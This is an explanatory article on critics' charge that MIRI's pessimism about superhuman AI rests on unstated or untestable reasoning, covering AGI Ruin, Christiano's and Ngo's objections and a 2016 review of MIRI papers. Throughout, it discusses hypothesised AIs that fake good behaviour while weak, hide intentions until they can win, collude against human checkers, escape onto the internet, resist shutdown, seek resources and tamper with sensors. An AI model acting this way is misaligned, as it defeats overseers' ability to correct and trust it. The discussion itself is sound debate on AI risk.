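# The charge that MIRI's pessimism about AI rests on unstated or untestable reasoning

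## What MIRI claims and how the complaint arose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its leaders believe that superhuman AI built with methods similar to today's would very probably kill everyone on Earth. Since 2021, other researchers, many of whom also think AI is dangerous, have complained that this confidence rests on reasoning that MIRI has never properly written out or that nobody could test before the predicted catastrophe.

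Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to hasten smarter-than-human AI. Within three years, by MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky had realised that someone would have to align such a machine's values with human ones, and the institute turned to that problem. His blog posts on reasoning also gave rise to LessWrong, the community blog where much of the dispute has taken place. From 2013 to 2018 MIRI worked mainly on the mathematical foundations of the problem. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is the primary author of most of that work, according to its *Our Team* page. By 2020 MIRI's leaders no longer expected their own research, or anyone else's, to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the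 development of superhuman AI.

### Training, alignment and the first critical try

A modern AI system is a neural network, which uses an enormous table of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A procedure called gradient descent, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It relies on a loss function, chosen by programmers, that scores how far each output falls from the one they wanted. Gradient descent works out whether nudging each weight up or down would lower that score, shifts all the weights a tiny step in the better direction, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. For a chatbot, the early examples are mostly human text, and the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next word. Later, human raters grade its answers, and further training pushes it towards answers they would grade highly. Engineers can read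 every weight and still not know why the network gives a particular answer. For these reasons, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which states the institute's current position, describes AIs as "grown" rather than designed.

The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same answers get the same score, even if one answers honestly because it has something like a commitment to honesty and the other because honesty scores well for now. This worries MIRI, which holds that developers have no method for instilling one of these inner dispositions rather than the other, and no reliable way to check afterwards which one they got.

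MIRI uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. "Alignment" is the technical problem of robustly directing such an AI at the objectives its makers intended. Many people use the word more loosely, to mean that a chatbot stays polite and refuses to help with crimes. Such behavior is weak evidence of alignment in MIRI's sense, since an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having their values.

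Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the fullest account of the first critical try, meaning the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. It lists 43 numbered points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the breadth of human ability, is likely to be fatal. One of his examples of a critical try is an AI smart enough to build nanotechnology and permitted to do so. Another is an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. Developers can run any number of weaker systems first, and Yudkowsky grants that they will do so and learn from the failures, but they cannot learn from a failure that kills them.

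He attributes nearly all of the danger to having only one try. With unlimited retries, he thinks people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He also sees a deadline, because he estimates that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to. The leader therefore cannot simply hold its system back and think. Either constraint alone would be terrible by historical standards, and he expects both.

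### How strong the claim is

In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he neither demands proof that an AI is safe nor thinks safe superintelligence is impossible. He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that actually work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He draws a comparison with the history of neural networks. For decades most networks passed their signals through a "sigmoid" function, which is complicated and carries the training signal badly through many layers. The function that replaced it, the ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It is far simpler and works much better, but the field took decades to discover and adopt it. Alignment may have simple answers too, but Yudkowsky argues that humanity will face the first critical try without them.

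His bar for success is low. He would accept a powerful AGI that performed some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He adds that practically all of the difficulty is in reducing the risk from near-certain extinction, and that anyone who did so could probably get it under 5 per cent with slightly more effort.

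This bar makes the pessimism a stronger claim. A few good considerations are enough to argue that nobody can guarantee safety, but arguing that even a 50% chance of avoiding a billion deaths is out of reach requires ruling out partial successes, lucky breaks and half-aligned systems that leave some people alive. The claim about effort also implies an unusual distribution of outcomes, with most at the two extremes and few in between. Yudkowsky states this in the preamble without arguing for it.

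MIRI's research leadership has since put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. The title of the 2025 book also has implied conditions, which *Book Review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spells out as anything like present conditions and anything close to current techniques. The reviewer then accepts the claim after adding "probably" before "dies". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has offered figures from 10 per cent within twenty years to more than 50 per cent, and MIRI quotes both in support of its alarm. A person can consider a 10 per cent risk an emergency and still think that nobody has justified a figure of 90 per cent.

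*AGI Ruin* and *The Problem* argue for the high figure roughly as follows. AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and no human games to study, and within three days it could outplay every human. An AI that can carry out a long project despite many obstacles has to keep steering towards some outcome, so a superintelligence will act as though it has goals. Training will leave it with unpredictable stand-ins for the goals its developers wanted, much as natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes but they went on to invent contraception. An AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more resources, and humans are an obstacle to all of this. The AI would win a conflict with humans, as a chess engine beats a person, and it would hide its intentions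 until it was able to win. Using only weak AIs does not help, because an AI weak enough to be safe could not stop the next laboratory from building a dangerous one. Many of the worst problems will first appear at dangerous levels of ability, so developers will meet them on the first critical try.

In the list, Yudkowsky does not argue for two of these steps. He assumes that his readers already accept "orthogonality", the thesis that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and "instrumental convergence", the point about survival and resources. He tells anyone who doubts them to look for a different introduction.

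### From the 2021 debates to the replies of 2026

The complaint took shape in late 2021, in a series of dialogues that MIRI held with other alignment researchers and published. Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano were Yudkowsky's main opponents. Much of Yudkowsky's case depends on "consequentialism", his term for planning that works back from a desired outcome and finds ways around obstacles. Ngo could not tell whether this was a precise concept or a suggestive metaphor. He asked for a full explanation or, since that was proving hard, for impressive predictions made in advance.

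A smaller episode from the same month shows the problem. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, condensed Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Ngo into four steps and sent the draft round for checking. Shah had called the steps Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase for things he had not described that way himself. He said the steps were answers to Ngo's questions, and different questions would have led him to emphasize different points. Shah accepted this but still wanted to know whether the argument was one of several independent lines, so that refuting it would make almost no difference to the overall view, or the core, so that refuting it would make a big difference.

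Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. He introduced it as "a poorly organized list of individual rants", which he released because he had tried several times to write an orderly version and failed. Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) on 19 June, listing 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He wrote that Yudkowsky's assertions went well beyond his arguments, but he agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that it might do so abruptly.

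Quintin Pope followed in the spring of 2023 with two essays. One objected at length to what Yudkowsky had said in a podcast interview, and the other attacked the comparison between training and human evolution. In October Matthew Barnett asked whether language models' evident grasp of human values had already undercut some of MIRI's older arguments. On 5 March 2024 Alex Turner published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a lightly edited memo for a retreat. "X-risk" is existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or something comparably bad. Turner objects to the explicit arguments, which he thinks misdescribe what training does.

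The book, published on 16 September 2025 for readers new to the debate, brought both MIRI's view and the complaint about it to a wider public. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, judged the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. A reply published by Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, called the central thesis unproven. Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu stated their objection in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists beside critiques by Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill. Part of the dispute over the book was about its use of misbehaving chatbots as evidence.

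In March 2026, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* used the list as the baseline for measuring four years of progress. In April, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reviewed Yudkowsky's points in light of the AI systems that had appeared since, and commenters ended up arguing about who had predicted what.

### Three complaints

Critics who call MIRI's view "unfalsifiable" or "not really an argument" may mean any of three things, and some mean all three.

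Critics may mean that MIRI has not written its reasons down. Christiano says that the arguments mostly do not exist in public in a form that others could examine carefully. In the discussion under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant was sure that Yudkowsky had more detailed intuitions behind his confidence, but found them inaccessible. Neither remark implies that the unstated reasons are bad, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are good.

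They may instead mean that the reasons MIRI has written down are wrong. Pope and Turner mostly argue this way, which is possible only because MIRI has stated reasons to dispute. Collier makes both complaints in one sentence, faulting the book for premises it does not fully explain and examples that do not quite make sense.

Critics may also mean that nothing could show the view wrong in time. Building a superintelligence with today's methods would test MIRI's claim, since it would be refuted if people survived, but it is hard to find evidence that could count against it before then. Yudkowsky expects a capable enough AI to fake good behaviour while it is weak, which would make good behaviour poor evidence of safety. MIRI compares testing an AI in a toy setting to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game, where they know you are watching. If that is right,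 a friendly AI and a patient hostile one would look much the same until a late stage. Lawfare's verdict of "unproven" is milder, and it would also apply to most forecasts, including ones people act on. It rests on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

A claim can be open to one of these complaints and not to the others. An experienced nurse may say that a patient looks wrong and will be in intensive care by morning. She may be unable to give a reason, but by morning everyone will know whether she was right. The safety case for a nuclear waste store can run to thousands of pages that any competent engineer can check, and it may be sound, but nobody now living will see whether the store holds for ten thousand years. An economist can publish a model with every assumption stated and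 a forecast for next year, yet the model may contain a blunder.

The complaints also call for different replies. A longer and better organised version of *AGI Ruin* might satisfy Christiano on the missing arguments without helping someone who wants to know what observation would change Yudkowsky's mind. A critic who makes all three complaints also has to explain how they are consistent. If Turner can show, from how gradient descent works, that one of MIRI's premises is false, then there is evidence against the view well before any catastrophe. The charge of untestability would then hold only if MIRI remained just as confident because its confidence never depended on that premise. Shah raised this issue in 2021, when he asked how much would change if someone refuted his four steps.

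## The critics' case that the confidence exceeds the stated arguments

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano grants most of what an outsider would find alarming in *AGI Ruin*. He expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" and sees no strong technical hurdle near the human level. Once AI has a large impact, he thinks the world will probably become unrecognisable within years, and possibly within months. He sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of the future if powerful unaligned systems were already running on a server farm. He does not count on governments either. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge of this size, and the response to COVID lowered his estimate.

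Christiano also grants technical points on which Yudkowsky's argument largely depends. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by giving its behaviour a numerical reward. Christiano doubts that anyone could build a reward that an arbitrarily clever AI could safely maximise. He also agrees that above some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all score well in training, because scoring well is how an AI keeps its influence over the world.

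In the discussion beneath the post, Christiano put the risk of humanity losing control in this way at more like 20 per cent than 99.99 per cent, with extinction a little less likely still. Christiano used the 99.99 for contrast, and MIRI has not published that figure, but its own is "upward of 90%". The 20 and 90 per cent figures are only roughly estimates of the same event. If they are treated as such, moving from 20 per cent (odds of one to four) to 90 per cent (nine to one) would take evidence 36 times more likely on MIRI's view than on the alternative. Reaching 99.99 per cent would take evidence about 40,000 times more likely. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky has many good considerations and pretty clear arguments for them, but nothing that justifies a shift of that size.

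Christiano admits, in a note at the head of his list of disagreements, that he states most of them without arguing for them. The post is therefore closer to a list of where one well-informed reader disagrees with *AGI Ruin* than to a refutation of it. Still, he mostly concludes that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, and that conclusion needs less support than near-certainty of death.

### Where Christiano thinks the steps fail

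*AGI Ruin* relies heavily on claims about generalization, the way a trained system behaves on inputs unlike the ones it trained on. Developers can't teach an AI to build nanotechnology safely by letting it fail a few thousand times, so they would have to train it on safer tasks and hope that its good behaviour carries over. Yudkowsky argues that it will not. Christiano considers many of the individual points roughly right but "way too sloppy to reach reasonable conclusions after several steps of inference". He makes the same complaint about Yudkowsky's reasoning on consequentialism and on the incentives that very different AIs would share.

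One of Christiano's examples is the leap from low intelligence to high. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a drastic difference between the AI that developers train and the AI that later acts in the world. Christiano sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that requires such a leap, since developers can keep training a system as its ability gradually rises. The leap becomes more plausible if ability itself jumps, which Yudkowsky expects, partly because of primate evolution. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies that analogy poorly. A reader who wants to check the claim about generalization therefore also has to check a claim about primate evolution. On the separate question of whether training can make an AI friendly, Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy and animal breeding a better one, because people can deliberately shape both breeding and training.

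Uncertainty about individual steps matters more as the number of steps grows. If a conclusion depends on five steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 59 per cent chance. For the conclusion to reach 90 per cent, each step would need about 98 per cent. This arithmetic applies only where the conclusion needs every step. Much of *AGI Ruin* instead lists separate obstacles, and failing at any one of several would be enough to kill everyone, so adding obstacles of that kind makes disaster more likely.

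Some researchers hope to have AIs check one another, for instance by training one system to find flaws in another's proposals. Yudkowsky objects that the AIs will cooperate with each other against the humans. Christiano answers that the scheme need not depend on what the AIs want, because gradient descent can select for whichever system raises the most compelling objections. To defeat the scheme, Yudkowsky needs to show both that the AIs would collude and that training could not select against it. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky switches between these claims without fully defending either, though he adds that he may be misreading this part of Yudkowsky's list.

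Christiano finds a similar slide in the idea of the first critical try, from the claim that people must get alignment right on that try to the claim that they can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures beforehand. He accepts only the first claim. *AGI Ruin* also allows for some learning, so the dispute is over how much. Yudkowsky expects many problems to stay hidden until late, partly because he expects AIs to fake good behaviour. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He argues that solving it would expose the problems it hides, so researchers could study those too, while failing to solve it would be fatal regardless of those problems.

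Christiano's impression is that Yudkowsky bases his estimate of alignment's difficulty largely on his own experience of working on the problem. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for "corrigibility", the property of an AI that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. Christiano considers this weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because society has spent very little effort on alignment and he doubts that MIRI could make significant progress on most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

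MIRI's failure to solve a problem may be only weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. Suppose that an institute of its size would fail at nine out of ten problems that the whole field could solve in the time available, and at all the problems that the field could not. Someone who began with even odds that the problem was out of reach should be only about 53 per cent confident of it after learning that the institute had failed. The failure would be much stronger evidence if every attempt had broken down for a common reason that also threatened untried approaches. In that case, the evidence would be the reason itself, and other people would need to see it.

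Christiano also objects to how Yudkowsky treats other people's projects, such as interpretability research, which tries to work out from a network's weights and internal activity how it reaches its outputs. Yudkowsky often objects to a particular way of using interpretability tools. Christiano points out that researchers can choose the details, so anyone who predicts that the research will fail has to argue against every version they might come up with. Yudkowsky reasons this way about AIs when he assumes that a clever enough AI will find some way to cause trouble, and does not think he needs to know which. Humans looking for a safe method also need only one that works. They are slower and less clever than such an AI, and they have a deadline, but Christiano thinks Yudkowsky treats this difference of degree as a difference of kind.

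Christiano also objects to Yudkowsky's claims about timing. Yudkowsky has argued that AIs could come to trust each other by reading each other's code. Christiano thinks early AIs will be far too messy for that and will have to judge one another by behaviour, as people do. He sees a consistent pattern in which Yudkowsky identifies something that will matter in the long run, then flatly asserts that it will matter soon. Because these predictions are about a later stage, though one still early enough to be fatal, nothing that has happened so far can conflict with them. Christiano says this makes Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess, and that Yudkowsky overrates it in hindsight. An argument for why these long-run considerations will matter early would at least give people something to examine in the meantime.

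Pessimistic arguments can still be written carefully. Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center, had published a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, and he counts at least ten difficulties in it of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*. About half appear in both. One is that if developers define a goal by what sensors show, an AI that can tamper with the sensors can reach the goal without doing what anyone wanted. Readers can follow that argument and look for errors in it. But it only establishes a difficulty, and a long list of difficulties does not by itself justify a probability of 90 per cent.

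Christiano also thinks that people with Yudkowsky's views have not engaged productively with those who disagree, and have often made it hard to do so. He doubts that Yudkowsky could pass an "ideological Turing test" by describing his opponents' position so well that they would take him for one of their own. A commenter then said they had privately written down their disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it came out, and that much of their list matched Christiano's, including the points about generalization, the first critical try and the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!", and wondered whether people had been afraid of the reception until Christiano spoke first. Others told him that his condescension had kept them quiet. The lack of published rebuttals before June 2022 is therefore poor evidence that readers found the arguments sound.

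### Forecasts or arguments

To Christiano, much of *AGI Ruin* seems to rest on intuitions and ways of thinking that Yudkowsky believes the previous twenty years confirmed. Christiano asks what could have trained them, and considers two answers.

Perhaps Yudkowsky's expectations improved as he watched AI and the world develop. If so, he should be able to state predictions that turn out systematically better than those of people without his intuitions. Christiano offers to make competing forecasts on any questions Yudkowsky thinks suitable, and guesses that Yudkowsky would do slightly worse. If there are no questions on which Yudkowsky's intuitions give him an advantage, Christiano thinks people should be very sceptical that those intuitions absorbed much evidence.

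Yudkowsky may have developed his intuitions about AI by working through many arguments rather than by observing the world. A mathematician can similarly develop a strong and reliable sense of whether a theorem is true before anyone has proved it, because proving many similar theorems has corrected her guesses. If two such mathematicians disagree about a theorem, neither can settle the matter by reporting how sure she feels, since both have good intuition and developed it in the same way. They have to settle it by proof. If Yudkowsky's intuitions did come from arguments, then he and his critics should likewise settle their differences by argument, and he should want to hear legitimate objections.

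On either answer, Yudkowsky should give other people something they can check. The dilemma would fail if intuitions could be well founded in some other way, and Christiano himself mentions that people can show understanding by doing things, such as building a technology that works. He does not think Yudkowsky has a record of that kind. He says that this is fine, but that it makes him expect the forecasts or the arguments even more. His case against this exception therefore depends on a judgment about Yudkowsky's career, and would not apply to, say, an engineer who had trained several leading AI systems and shared Yudkowsky's fears.

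A theory can also gain support by explaining past events, as theories of the Earth's history do, even if it is little help in forecasting next year. Christiano allowed for this in the discussion, saying that the evidence could in theory consist of "retrodictions about history". But someone who knows how events turned out can easily believe that their theory implied them all along. Guarding against this again requires a written argument, as when a geologist shows colleagues step by step how a theory leads to the facts and why rival theories do not.

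A harder case for Christiano is a theory that predicts the eventual outcome but little about the near future. An engineer who understands metal fatigue may be confident that a bridge will fail within thirty years, yet be no better than anyone else at predicting what it will do next week. Losing a bet about next week would not count against her theory. But her knowledge comes from other bridges and from laboratory test pieces, where her theory made predictions that came true. Yudkowsky's equivalent is what he calls deep knowledge, meaning general constraints such as conservation of energy. An intuition that broad should be testable in other areas, even if near-term AI progress is not one of them. Christiano's demand for forecasts is still reasonable, but he may have been looking for them in too narrow a field.

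The comparison with mathematicians is limited because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what gradient descent will produce in machines that do not exist yet, and neither can derive the answer from premises the other accepts. They might argue for a year without either changing his intuitions. Even so, a thorough public argument would show outsiders which premise the two disagree about, and someone might then find a way to test it.

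### Right but unable to explain

Ngo spent much of the 2021 dialogues asking Yudkowsky to explain his reasoning. Yudkowsky had told him many times how hard it was to get these ideas across. In the comments on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Ngo concluded that someone who understood the ideas well enough to justify such confidence would have found them easier to explain, and would have had much more to say about the details of consequentialism and human evolution. He had some sympathy, since Yudkowsky had dealt in the past with people who were very bad at following his arguments, but by 2022 he believed that the arguments' lack of detail had become the bigger obstacle.

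Ngo called the intuitions excellent about the broad direction of progress at a very high level of abstraction. But he thought they were too abstract to include the particulars he expected solutions to alignment to depend on, such as which systems people build first and how. He advised those who found the intuitions compelling to stop defending them in general terms and work them out in detail, for example with toy models or by breaking the concept of consequentialism into parts.

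Another commenter objected that experts can have correct intuitions that they can't fully explain. Outsiders may ask for an explanation and withhold belief until they get one, but an expert's own confidence should depend on being right, not on how easily the expert can persuade others. This is a good objection to Ngo's inference as he first put it, because a person can know something without being good at explaining it.

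Ngo agreed that it was a judgment call and gave three considerations that inform his own judgment. First, explaining something to other experts should be much easier than explaining it to the public. Second, explaining it to experts should be much easier than persuading them. Third, people are much more likely to have correct intuitions if they have a clear sense of what evidence would strengthen those intuitions. He did not think Yudkowsky did particularly well on any of these. The third was why he had pressed Yudkowsky in 2021 for predictions instead of "postdictions". Yudkowsky had seemed confused that Ngo cared about the difference, which made Ngo trust Yudkowsky's intuitions less.

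These criteria are useful because they do not require the expert to persuade anyone. Yudkowsky would meet the second if Ngo and Christiano could state his reasoning accurately, even if they still rejected it. But after many thousands of words, Ngo was still asking what consequentialism meant. The first criterion is less reliable. Experts have settled ways of thinking about their subject, and an idea that doesn't fit them can be harder to explain to a specialist than to a newcomer. Yudkowsky's supporters could argue that this is what happened. That defense does not apply to the third criterion, because knowing what evidence would strengthen your own belief does not depend on the audience.

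Christiano also accepted that intuition could bring someone to high confidence they could not explain well, but he held that it must still be tested against predictions of some kind, including the many small ones people make in practical work. If Yudkowsky's intuitions came from sound reasoning, he should be right more often than his opponents when they examined a particular argument closely, even if he could not produce a convincing write-up. Yudkowsky replies that some kinds of understanding are hard to write down. Until readers can check that claim, those who adopt his level of confidence are deferring to him, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues from his older forecasts that he has not earned that deference.

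### When experts' intuitions deserve trust

Psychologists have studied this problem in other professions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein compared two bodies of research that seemed to conflict. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often works very well. They expected to disagree on many issues but found they mostly did not.

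One case they describe supports the commenter who objected to Ngo. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. By asking about specific incidents, researchers identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers made them into a training programme for new staff. The nurses knew more than they could explain unaided, but questioning drew out much of that knowledge, and other people could then check it and learn it. Similarly, the greatest chess players see patterns that other grandmasters miss, but the weaker players can recognise that the stronger player is right once someone leads them through the pattern.

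Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues to what will happen next, and long practice in that environment with quick, clear feedback. Nurses and firefighters meet both conditions, but long-term political forecasters do not. The experts in Philip Tetlock's long study of such forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

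Confidence is no substitute for a stated argument. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he felt sure he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his conviction persisted. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy, and a worldview that one person has been building for twenty years will usually fit together well.

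Professionals are often expert in some parts of their job and not in others. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. The same distinction applies to the skills MIRI's subject requires. Researchers have found genuine expertise in mathematics, and MIRI's staff have worked on mathematical problems for years. People can also practise judging how a network will behave after a given kind of training, since they can train one and look, although this was not MIRI's main work. Forecasting how AI will develop over decades is much closer to the forecasting Tetlock studied. By definition, no one can have practised for the first critical try.

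Yudkowsky has spent a great deal of time finding flaws in other people's safety proposals, and when he points to a real one, the proposer can often see it. This gives him some feedback, but mostly about one kind of error. Someone who wrongly accepts a bad proposal may soon hear from a colleague who has found the flaw, but someone who wrongly dismisses a good one may never find out, because a dismissed proposal is less likely to be tried. Years of such work could make a person very good at detecting flaws and still leave them with no idea how many are fatal, which is what the high figure depends on.

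This research concerns judgments that come to mind without reasons. MIRI has also given reasons for its pessimism, so the research does not count against the pessimism itself. It applies equally to confident intuitions on the other side, because Christiano's 20 per cent is a judgment about the same event, which no one has practised predicting. He conceded something close to this in his agreements, where he wrote that on the highest-level questions people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning because experience would not correct them in time. If so, intuition deserves less weight here than in most fields, and written arguments deserve more.

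### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

Six years before Christiano's post, Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI, which it had found especially hard to evaluate, and sought outside experts' views of the institute's work. It asked MIRI for its best recent results and received five, all from MIRI's programme on the mathematical foundations of reasoning. Twelve people wrote reviews: seven computer science professors, one graduate student, and four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Christiano. An Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

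One MIRI paper proposed a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet worked out. Standard probability theory gives the statement "the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, since computation alone would settle it, but a sensible person who has not done the computation would say about one in ten. The method's answers improve with more computing time. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one reviewer objects that the method is extremely slow and that stopping it early would leave no guarantee that its answer was any good.

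Reviewers liked another paper much better. It described software in which a program can reason about programs that check proofs about other programs, to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer called it an important milestone and estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One of the funder's advisers still doubted that it had much to do with safety, because the adviser did not expect real AI systems to work mainly by proving theorems.

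Overall, the reviewers judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It still provided some funding partly because it was unsure of its verdict, and it noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

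MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, a poor review would not show whether the work was good or bad. Yudkowsky's explanation, in an email before the review, was that the ideas which eventually make AI safe will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took hard-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still flailing. He may have been right, but this reasoning left reviewers with hardly any way to find for or against MIRI.

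Soares was more willing to commit himself, and sent Open Philanthropy percentage forecasts before the reviews. They appear in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. He gave the proof-checking paper a 10 per cent chance of a "good" verdict from an outside reviewer, and it got the most favourable review. He also said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found gaps in the main proof of a different paper, which a colleague of his filled. Two misses on a handful of papers are weak evidence, but they show that a leading member of MIRI could put numbers on a question he had strong intuitions about and be publicly wrong.

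In his reply, Soares agreed with many of the reviewers' criticisms and traced the remaining disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought it more likely that basic research would change what kind of AI came first. He attributed MIRI's choice of problems to "inchoate mathematical intuitions" and said that the reasoning behind them had been really difficult to convey. He hoped the intuitions would become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to. Ngo ran into the same difficulty with Yudkowsky five years later.

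MIRI later wrote up its work on "logical induction", a more general method for reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, and this time an outstanding machine learning researcher reviewed the result very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) cites this review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, although its advisers remained sceptical on balance. Once MIRI's intuitions had led to a theorem, an outside expert could recognise its value, much as Christiano's comparison with mathematicians would suggest.

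The review has very little bearing on whether AI will kill everyone. The reviewers weren't asked about that. They judged MIRI's papers, and its pessimism was one of its reasons for writing them, not a result they established. The danger could be real even if the research was worthless. The review matters more for Christiano's point about MIRI's failed attempts. If the institute's best work over eighteen months amounted to what one unsupervised graduate student could do in a few years, then its failure to solve alignment is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. That inference needs some care, because the funder had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff.

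## MIRI's answer that some understanding resists being written down

In September 2021 Soares moderated a debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky on Discord, a chat service, and MIRI published the logs with little editing. Much of MIRI's reply to the complaint about unstated reasoning is in these logs and the discussions that followed. In the first conversation, Yudkowsky argued that people overestimate how far an AI could advance in science without becoming able to take over the world, because they don't know what the two abilities have in common. When Ngo suggested discussing what they had in common, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it before. He said he could barely explain quantum mechanics to some people, and that this was one of the harder things "which defeat my abilities as an explainer".

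He and MIRI have given four explanations for the missing written case, and some are better than others.

### Why no complete written case existed

Yudkowsky thinks much of his understanding came from working through examples until he could see one structure in many places, and that a summary of the structure doesn't give readers that practice. When Ngo asked what he meant by "utility", roughly a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, he answered that Ngo "would have to do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". He did suggest one possible set, in which someone shows you an agent whose choices supposedly fit no consistent set of wants, you work out how to take its money, and you repeat this a few dozen times. Suppose a man will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. After three trades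 he has an apple again and is three pence poorer.

A student can read the rules of integration and still be unable to integrate. In a later session with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages, so money spent on universities and journals does not reliably produce it. If he is right, an essay may be the wrong way to teach what he knows. A music teacher who cannot write a manual can still set exercises and point to pupils who play well, but Yudkowsky says he does not know which exercises to set.

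Yudkowsky also says that he did write some of it down and people misread it. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and each version builds a better successor. Ngo thought he had relied too heavily on this idea. Yudkowsky replied that he had offered self-improvement only as the way an already capable AI would get much further, not as the way AI would first reach human breadth. He thinks readers make such errors because he spends a long time on the point where an opponent got stuck, and they conclude that it was the centre of his view.

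A sympathetic reader found independent support for this in December 2021, when he went back through Yudkowsky's older essays and saw that Yudkowsky had been describing this kind of knowledge for thirteen years. The reader had himself misunderstood one of the essays. He thought Yudkowsky's example of deep knowledge was general relativity, when it was Einstein's sense of what physical laws look like, which let him find the theory. This history makes it hard to believe that Yudkowsky is hiding an argument he knows to be bad. Another reader was uneasy about the exercise and compared it to the Bible, whose verses are loose enough for believers to reinterpret as new evidence comes in. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the reconstructed idea rules out some outcomes. Still, the argument is not yet legible if a friendly reader has to study thirteen years of essays to recover it.

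The preamble to *AGI Ruin* gives another explanation. People have different ideas about why AI would be survivable, and each wants a different point answered first. In the first transcript, Yudkowsky says that people used to doubt that superintelligence was possible at all, or that an intelligent machine could have any goal, while most people around Open Philanthropy now get stuck on other points. These differences explain why the transcripts wander and why the list of 43 points is in no particular order, but they are a weak excuse for having no complete case. Textbook authors also have readers with different misconceptions, and they answer all the common ones and add an index.

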